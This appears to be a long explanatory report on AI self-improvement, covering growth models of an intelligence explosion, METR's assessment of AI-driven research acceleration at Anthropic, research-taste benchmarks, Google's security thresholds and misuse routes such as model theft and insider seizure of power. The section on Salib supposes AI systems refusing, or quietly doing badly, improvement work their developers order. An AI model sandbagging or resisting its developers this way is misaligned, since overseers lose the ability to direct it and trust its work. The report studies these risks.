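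Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers, which by itself would multiply the percentage growth rate by 1.52. But the remaining problems are harder, which divides the rate by 1.32. Growth is then about 15% faster, so the next doubling takes less time. If β is 0.8 instead, the harder problems divide the rate by 1.74, and the next doubling takes longer even though AI does all the research.

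The model leaves out some things that would make progress faster. It assumes that AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer, which is why Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound. It also holds computing power fixed, though a company with better AI would probably earn more and buy more chips. A 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which Cunningham quotes, includes both this economic feedback loop and the benefits that research in one field brings to others. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns.

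Eth and Davidson, whose 2025 paper defined the software intelligence explosion, also use the letter r, but for the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. In the symbols used here, that is λ ÷ β. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, their r is 1.5, while the exponent in the growth equation is 1.2. The two are easy to confuse because both cross 1 where λ equals β, but the confusion matters only when comparing their sizes. Below, "returns to software research" means Eth and Davidson's quantity.

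### Why generation time matters

Developers have to design, train and test a better AI system before it can help develop the next one. Generation time is how long one such round takes. The growth equation leaves out this delay by treating improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better system sped up research immediately.

Ord showed in August 2026 that this delay changes the conclusion. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, so capability is still finite at the end of the year as long as each round adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each round adds the square of the current level, which would produce a singularity in the continuous model. Capability then grows from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over four rounds, which is extremely fast but still finite.

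For capability to become infinite in finite time, two conditions must hold. The gains must add up without limit, and the generation times must shrink towards zero so fast that their sum is finite:

total time = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

Here T₁ is the length of the first round, T₂ that of the second, and so on. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit. The total gain can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The same small gain in every round is then enough, but even very large gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

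The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the best-known example in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

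In the idealised story, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because a chip factory needs at least that long to change its equipment, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years and make the computers 16 times as fast. After that there are four doublings a year, so speed grows 16-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would make the computers another 256 times as fast. The limit removes the singularity but would make little difference to anyone who has to keep up with these machines.

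Some minimum generation time seems very likely. Ord points out that the feedback loops in AI development range from seconds (an agent rewriting its own instructions) to months (training a new model) to decades (inventing a new way to make chips). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors, which would shorten one of the longer loops, but they don't suggest that this could go on indefinitely.

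Ord therefore thinks it more plausible that progress would begin at the speed of human research and accelerate while AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, then level off as capability approaches a ceiling. The kind of chip, the kind of algorithm or a lack of training data could set that ceiling below the limit of intelligence itself, and the process might stall much earlier because of some weakness in the system that started it.

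In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the term "Type I" growth explosion for growth that keeps accelerating without ever reaching infinity, and "Type II" for growth that does reach infinity. Ord adds that Type I is the normal result of accelerating growth when each round takes time, although it can't occur in the standard equation.

Rising growth rates don't show that an intelligence explosion is heading for a singularity, where the curve would reach infinity in a finite time. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but the curve would have no singularity. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He suggests requiring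 the leading companies to report their generation times.

He also warns against treating any of this as reassurance. Even if the shape of the curve never changed, AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress each year.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers estimate the returns to research effort by comparing how much effort went into a type of software with how much more efficient it became. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) does this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, where improvements would compound, but the ranges are wide and include values above and below 1. Research inputs and outputs are also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill conclude that a software intelligence explosion is quite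 plausible at face value, or at least hard to rule out.

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden forecast how much AI could accelerate AI progress, using guesses about the returns to software research that ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They imagined AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which would multiply research labour by 900. They estimated about a 60% chance that such AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates come from a model and depend mainly on their judgements about its inputs.

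Whether the exponent in the growth equation is slightly above or slightly below the threshold of 1 makes surprisingly little difference over any range that matters soon. If the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings, which raise capability about a thousandfold, take 8.6 years with an exponent of 1.05, which is explosive, and 11.7 years with an exponent of 0.95, which eventually fizzles out. The two curves diverge dramatically only much later, by which time a ceiling or a minimum generation time may have limited growth. Exponents well away from 1 make a much larger difference, and the published ranges include plenty of them.

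### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. If λ were 0.6, multiplying the labour by 900 would speed up research about 59 times, but only if labour were all that research needed. If a project spent four-fifths of its time on thinking and writing code, and the rest waiting for experiments to finish, it would become only five times as fast even if unlimited labour made the thinking and coding instant.

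Economists ask how far one input, such as labour, can substitute for another, such as computing power. If labour substitutes well, a huge team of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computers by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and reasoning more carefully about the results. If the two are complements, like drivers and lorries, adding researchers without adding computers soon stops helping.

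In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether computing power and labour are substitutes or complements. Two reasonable versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. They found that the two were substitutes when they counted computing power in the ordinary way, but complements when they accounted for the growing size of the leading models by counting how many experiments near that size a company could run.

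The disagreement is about how large AI experiments need to be. If most useful discoveries come from small experiments whose results carry over to large models, the ordinary count is right, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion early on. If researchers must test ideas at close to full size, the necessary experiments require more computing power with each generation of models. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, which eases the constraint as progress continues. That helps less if the leading models also grow.

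Data from four companies over a decade can't settle whether self-improvement would accelerate or run out, especially since people did nearly all the research for most of that decade. AIs doing research at 30 times human speed might make much better use of scarce experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill's call for experiments seems right, because more analysis of the same history is unlikely to help much.

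### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues that defenders of the singularity hypothesis carry the burden of proof and have not met it. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Very few things grow that fast for that long. In 1960, a well-known model of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The model described the trend of its time rather well, but population growth later slowed.

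Much of Thorstad's evidence concerns how new ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies added vastly more people and money. Thorstad adds that the problems themselves are harder, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty.

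This is a convincing case for a positive β, but the growth model already includes β, as Thorstad acknowledges of several such models. An explosion requires only that λ be larger than β. Research productivity in chips collapsed, yet progress stayed exponential for four decades because research effort kept growing. Human effort can't keep growing like that forever, since there are only so many engineers to hire. AI effort would grow as the software improved, but the estimates have not settled whether it would grow fast enough.

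Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

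Ord gives a reason to be careful with the evidence from games. Chess players' strength is usually reported as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means roughly ten-to-one odds of winning, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade, which is exponential. Neither scale is the true one, and Thorstad could fairly answer that the same caution applies to anyone who claims exponential growth in intelligence, since they have also chosen a scale.

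Changing the scale in this way can't create or remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Other measures can be more misleading. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at the tasks in question, even if it is no better at anything else. Ord thinks METR's widely used measure of time horizons behaves somewhat like this. A time horizon that shot up towards infinity would show near-perfect reliability on a fairly narrow set of tasks.

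Thorstad's strongest point may be about how much growth the hypothesis requires. Intelligence that doubled every two years would still take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow for most people who speak of an explosion. His arguments are much weaker against a shorter burst. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and a few quick generations beyond current models might be enough to justify worry about misuse.

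### Weak links and slow experiments

A process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. In a 2026 paper, Charles Jones similarly argues that automating intelligence would make economic growth accelerate, but that "weak links" would slow the acceleration, and the vast majority of them would have to be automated away first.

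This is more reassuring about the economy as a whole than about AI research. The economy has many weak links, from building permits to the time it takes to grow food. AI research has fewer because so much of it happens on computers, though it still depends on chips, electricity and the time needed to train a model. Explosive growth in software could therefore come well before explosive growth in the economy, or without it. Even a tenfold limit on the speed-up would, by Ord's arithmetic, allow a decade of progress every year.

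In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) examines one bottleneck, the time that tests take. In his simulations, an agent searches for improvements by testing ideas one at a time. Greater intelligence makes the agent better at picking a promising idea but doesn't make the tests faster. An agent that always picks the best idea is therefore at most ten times as fast as one that picks it in a tenth of cases and otherwise guesses. When each test took 100 times as long, to represent work in the physical world, even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

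The limit follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. Besides choosing well from a list, a cleverer scientist can design experiments that rule out a dozen ideas at once and develop theories that make some experiments unnecessary. But more intelligence doesn't make cells divide or metals fatigue any faster. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work, so his argument applies more to what AI could do with physical technology than to the improvement of AI software.

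### Is intelligence the kind of thing that explodes?

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to the idea of an isolated mind making itself more intelligent. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain without language, books, tools and other people would not accomplish much, and no individual has ever designed a greater intelligence alone. Civilisation does that sort of work, and it has long been improving itself without a runaway increase in intelligence. Chollet added that science is also a self-improving system, and that its progress looks roughly linear despite exponential growth in the number of scientists.

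The point about surroundings is a good objection to a single, isolated machine. It applies less to an AI company, where thousands of copies of a model might work with the company's tools, its data and most of what people have ever written. The point about science is the familiar one that new ideas get harder to find, and whether progress looks linear depends on the choice of scale as much as it does in chess.

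In 2019, Chollet proposed that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently rather than the possession of skills. On that view, a model that gets better at a hundred tasks only because its developers used a hundred times as much data and computing power has not become more intelligent. An explosion of skill could therefore happen without an explosion of intelligence. The distinction matters for the theory of mind, but an attacker who wanted to break into a power company would care about the model's skill.

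Chalmers answered doubts about the concept more generally, by speaking only of particular abilities and asking how they correlate. That may also be the most useful way to frame the question about misuse. It narrows the prediction too, because some abilities could improve quickly while others stayed the same. Ord mentions one reason to expect this. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and progress might level off on tasks that are harder to check.

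### Would an AI system want to improve itself?

All of these objections concern whether AI systems could keep improving themselves. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most systems able to do so would have good reasons not to. Writers on AI risk usually assume that such systems would improve themselves, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor, replies that if people should fear a machine that is more capable than they are and has different goals, as these writers argue, then a machine should fear its more capable successor for the same reasons.

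Salib doubts that an AI system could simply give its successor the same goal, because training often produces goals that differ from the ones the trainer had in mind. In his example, a system rewarded for making paper clips makes them by bending metal, and comes to value bending for its own sake. If it builds a stronger successor and trains it with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting paper clips in moulds is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would be better at making paper clips, but the original values bending, so the successor would be a dangerous rival for the world's metal.

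Whether an AI system would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to make sure a successor shares its goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and controlling a successor's goals the hardest. If so, a system would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could control its successor's goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He also argues that AI systems could cooperate better than people can to resist an arms race among themselves.

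The argument somewhat weakens the old picture of a machine that secretly rewrites itself to gain power. Chalmers had already written in 2010 that AI systems might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors is not in their interests. He thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines would lack the motive to pursue one, or would have motives against it.

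But the argument does not cover improvement that people order. If a system refused, or quietly did the work badly, its developers would presumably try to train the reluctance out of it. Salib grants that people might build superintelligent machines without any help from AI, and that they could use AI for bioterrorism or chemical warfare even if it never improved itself.

People also seem unlikely to hold back AI development. When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, someone asked whether the government might try to prevent AI of human level or beyond because of the risk of such an explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since that would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build such AI first.

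## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Whether self-improvement accelerates depends partly on how much AI adds to research. Some measurements from inside AI companies were public by late 2026. The best one suggests that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. The evidence that these gains compound is much weaker.

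### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. As Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

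METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but apparently not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

The main public evidence is an index called AECI. The research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and AECI is Anthropic's own version. METR compared how steeply the scores of Anthropic's models rose in two periods:

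speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in roughly two. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

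"Two years of earlier progress" is also partly an extrapolation. The newest models score higher than any from the earlier period, so the figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. And the benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where AI may be improving fastest.

Readers can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who saw all of it might not agree with METR.

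One reason to take the judgement seriously is that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Is AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this figure substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain the change, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

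The main rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from reasoning models, which learn through extensive trial and error to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and that the best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times steeper. After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original pace, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

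This fits the public data well. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, when Anthropic's trend changed. METR's 80% is about the current acceleration, so both could be right if reasoning training started the speed-up and AI assistance now sustains it. Outsiders can't test that without the redacted evidence.

One unusually strong model may also be distorting the trend. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a sudden jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no faster progress afterwards. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump could explain the public models' scores, but Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated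 speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

Anthropic's earlier public statements about its pace were more cautious, and METR criticised the evidence behind them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed in its May review, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The more serious flaw was that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

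The next risk report, in August, did address acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR has a similar problem with public models. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

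METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The numerical difference is trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress as its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

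In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra argued in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold.

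That announcement was a forecast based on expected progress, not a new measurement. Anthropic knows more about its next models than outsiders do, so the forecast deserves some weight. But a company preparing to sell shares may have reasons to describe its progress as fast, although it would have to answer to investors for a misleading filing.

### Comparable evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published a different measure of progress, which shows an even sharper change. It tested 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 on the same sample from its own codebase and released their log-perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as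 fast.

This result is some evidence that the acceleration is not just a quirk of Anthropic's index, since it comes from another company and another kind of test. But it does not mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Predictions also improve when a company trains larger models on more data, and the curve alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that, how much came from better research, or how much AI contributed to either. A steady fall in log-perplexity also may not bring a steady gain in useful abilities.

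The evidence from Google is weaker. Alphabet, its parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, which reflects how its programmers work but is very little evidence of the pace of its research.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

Writing code faster helps less if people still have to decide what to try. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments and to interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability under controlled conditions.

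They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. The model under test could only design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each run could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing time each side needed for the same score:

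compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that on average it needed about 17 hours of computing time to match what a human expert achieved in 40. An average run cost $282, while the expert cost $9,123. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

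Newer models reach good results sooner, but the quality of their final results is not improving any faster. Measured against the expert's final score, it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period.

The models also did not come up with anything truly new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and none contained a component that was not already in the literature. This may reflect the test more than the models, since the human experts' solutions contained no new components either. A few days with one chip is probably not enough to produce new ideas often.

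The problems were also better defined than those in real research. Each had a quick, reliable score, and nobody had to decide whether the problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop isn't statistically significant, and the human experts always had the score, so they might have done worse without it too. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

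AI does worse in tests that use human opinion as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated proposals with the research that human communities pursued, and found that the agents fell well short. They could find the directions a field was working on but were worse at turning them into the concrete approaches people chose. Using up to 17 times as many agents did not close the gap. Both tests would penalise a model for having better ideas than people. TasteVal avoids this by scoring results, but it does not test how well AI chooses problems, which may be where AI is weakest.

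### Anthropic's productivity figures

The most quoted figures, which give the share of code written by AI, are the hardest to convert into research progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's June essay, *When AI Builds Itself*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. This share can rise without much effect on research if AI writes a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

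The essay also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the increase would mean for productivity if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every economic model Kwa used, a researcher's effective output more than doubled, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

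A simple example shows how much depends on them. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, and code has weight w:

increase in output = 8^w

If w is one half, writing eight times as much code makes the researcher 2.8 times as productive. If w is one quarter, it makes them only 1.7 times as productive. The gain is smaller still if much of the new code is padding. Anthropic has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so some of the gain is delayed while code waits for review.

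Staff estimates are higher. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold increase would require AI to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast on everything, including meetings, which it considers very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

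Anthropic's most striking figure comes from a test it repeats with each model, in which Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world speed-up in training, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. A company that has already tuned its training code would not get a 52-fold improvement.

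The essay's evidence on judgement needs to be read with even more care. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025.

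But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If all research decisions were of these two kinds, researchers would have to choose badly more than about 68% of the time for a model to make the better choice in most cases. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence that the models are improving than that they have overtaken the researchers they work with.

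Anthropic also let a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the high score does not mean that the agents nearly solved the problem.

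### Helping, speeding up and compounding

People often use these figures to support three different claims: that AI helps researchers, that it makes AI progress faster, and that the gains compound.

The evidence that AI helps researchers is strong and doesn't depend on any single figure. Even the sceptical estimates say AI speeds up engineering by a factor well above 1, and TasteVal found that the best model designs some kinds of experiments more efficiently than experts do.

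AI probably also speeds up AI progress, at least at Anthropic. The productivity figures can't establish this, because experiments still have to wait for chips. METR's assessment comes closest to establishing it, because it measures how fast the models themselves improve, but its estimate of how much is due to AI rests on a judgement about evidence that the public can't see.

No measurement yet shows that the gains compound. METR's main estimate compares the slopes of two straight lines, and a single, lasting boost to Anthropic from AI would produce much the same graph. Compounding would make the second line curve upwards, but a year of scattered scores is too little to tell a curve from a line. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads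 to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds".

Economic models give a rough idea of how strong the feedback would have to be. In a September 2026 paper, Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra ECI point raised effective research effort by about 17%. They put the actual effect at about 9%, based on reported productivity gains. Jaffe and Sherburn build on this work by adding the improvement in choosing experiments, which it left out. Progress then becomes self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress becomes self-sustaining only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

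Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The calculations depend on a trend from small, tidy problems on one chip carrying over to the largest training projects. Repeating METR's assessment in a year would be a direct test. If Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice the old rate, the gain would look like a single boost. If they were improving at four times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power, that would be much better evidence of compounding than anyone has now.

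## How self-improvement would add to misuse

A model that speeds up AI research adds to the danger of misuse indirectly, because whoever controls it might use it to build another model that is better at hacking, weapons work or almost anything else. Google relies on this reasoning in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, which calls skill at machine-learning research a "cross-cutting risk factor". The skill could contribute to several kinds of severe harm, including misuse and harm from AI systems with unintended goals.

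### Google's two research thresholds

A model reaches Google's acceleration threshold once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google gives no number for "substantially". To reach the much higher automation threshold, a model must be able to do all the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

Google recommends security levels for the weights of such models, using the five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, and level 4 should also stop most routine operations by the states that are best at hacking. Google's own "level 2+" is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded groups without state backing.

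| What the model can do | Security level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal the model |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm |
| Accelerate AI research | 3 | A thief could move on to stronger models and other dangerous abilities |
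| Automate AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon go far beyond the other thresholds |

Google would guard an automated researcher more closely than a model that could help someone start an epidemic. This is understandable, because the small groups that need the biology model's help probably can't steal it, and a state that could steal it probably has biologists already. An automated researcher would be most useful to the organisations best at stealing it, and it could give them abilities that nobody has prepared a defence against.

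Google recommends only security level 3 for acceleration because stricter security would slow its own work. It also expects the speed-up to come from models combined with a company's tools and working methods, so a thief who stole only the weights would get only part of the benefit.

One weakness in how Google applies these levels is that it may accept less security for a model if other companies protect similar models no better. That makes sense for one company, since a thief could steal a similar model from a competitor, but if every company reasoned this way, none would have to improve. Google itself says the whole field would need to adopt level 4.

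The field has not done so. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below security level 3. Google recommends roughly that level for a model that accelerates research, and Anthropic probably has such a model, based on METR's estimate of the speed-up. Both companies are at least one level short of what Google recommends for full automation.

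Besides theft, the literature describes at least three other ways self-improvement could make misuse worse. Each involves different people and could fail at a different point.

| Route | Who | What they need | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a stolen model | Mainly a state | The weights, research know-how and a great deal of computing power | Building a much better successor without the owner's computers |
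| Progress that outruns safeguards | Any malicious user | Access to a new model | Getting the model before its developer has protected it |
| A widening lead | The leading company or state | The best model and enough computers to run it on a vast scale | Turning better software into physical power before others react |
| Seizure of power by insiders | A ruler, senior officials or company executives | Privileged access to an obedient system | Getting armed forces to comply |

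### Improving a stolen model

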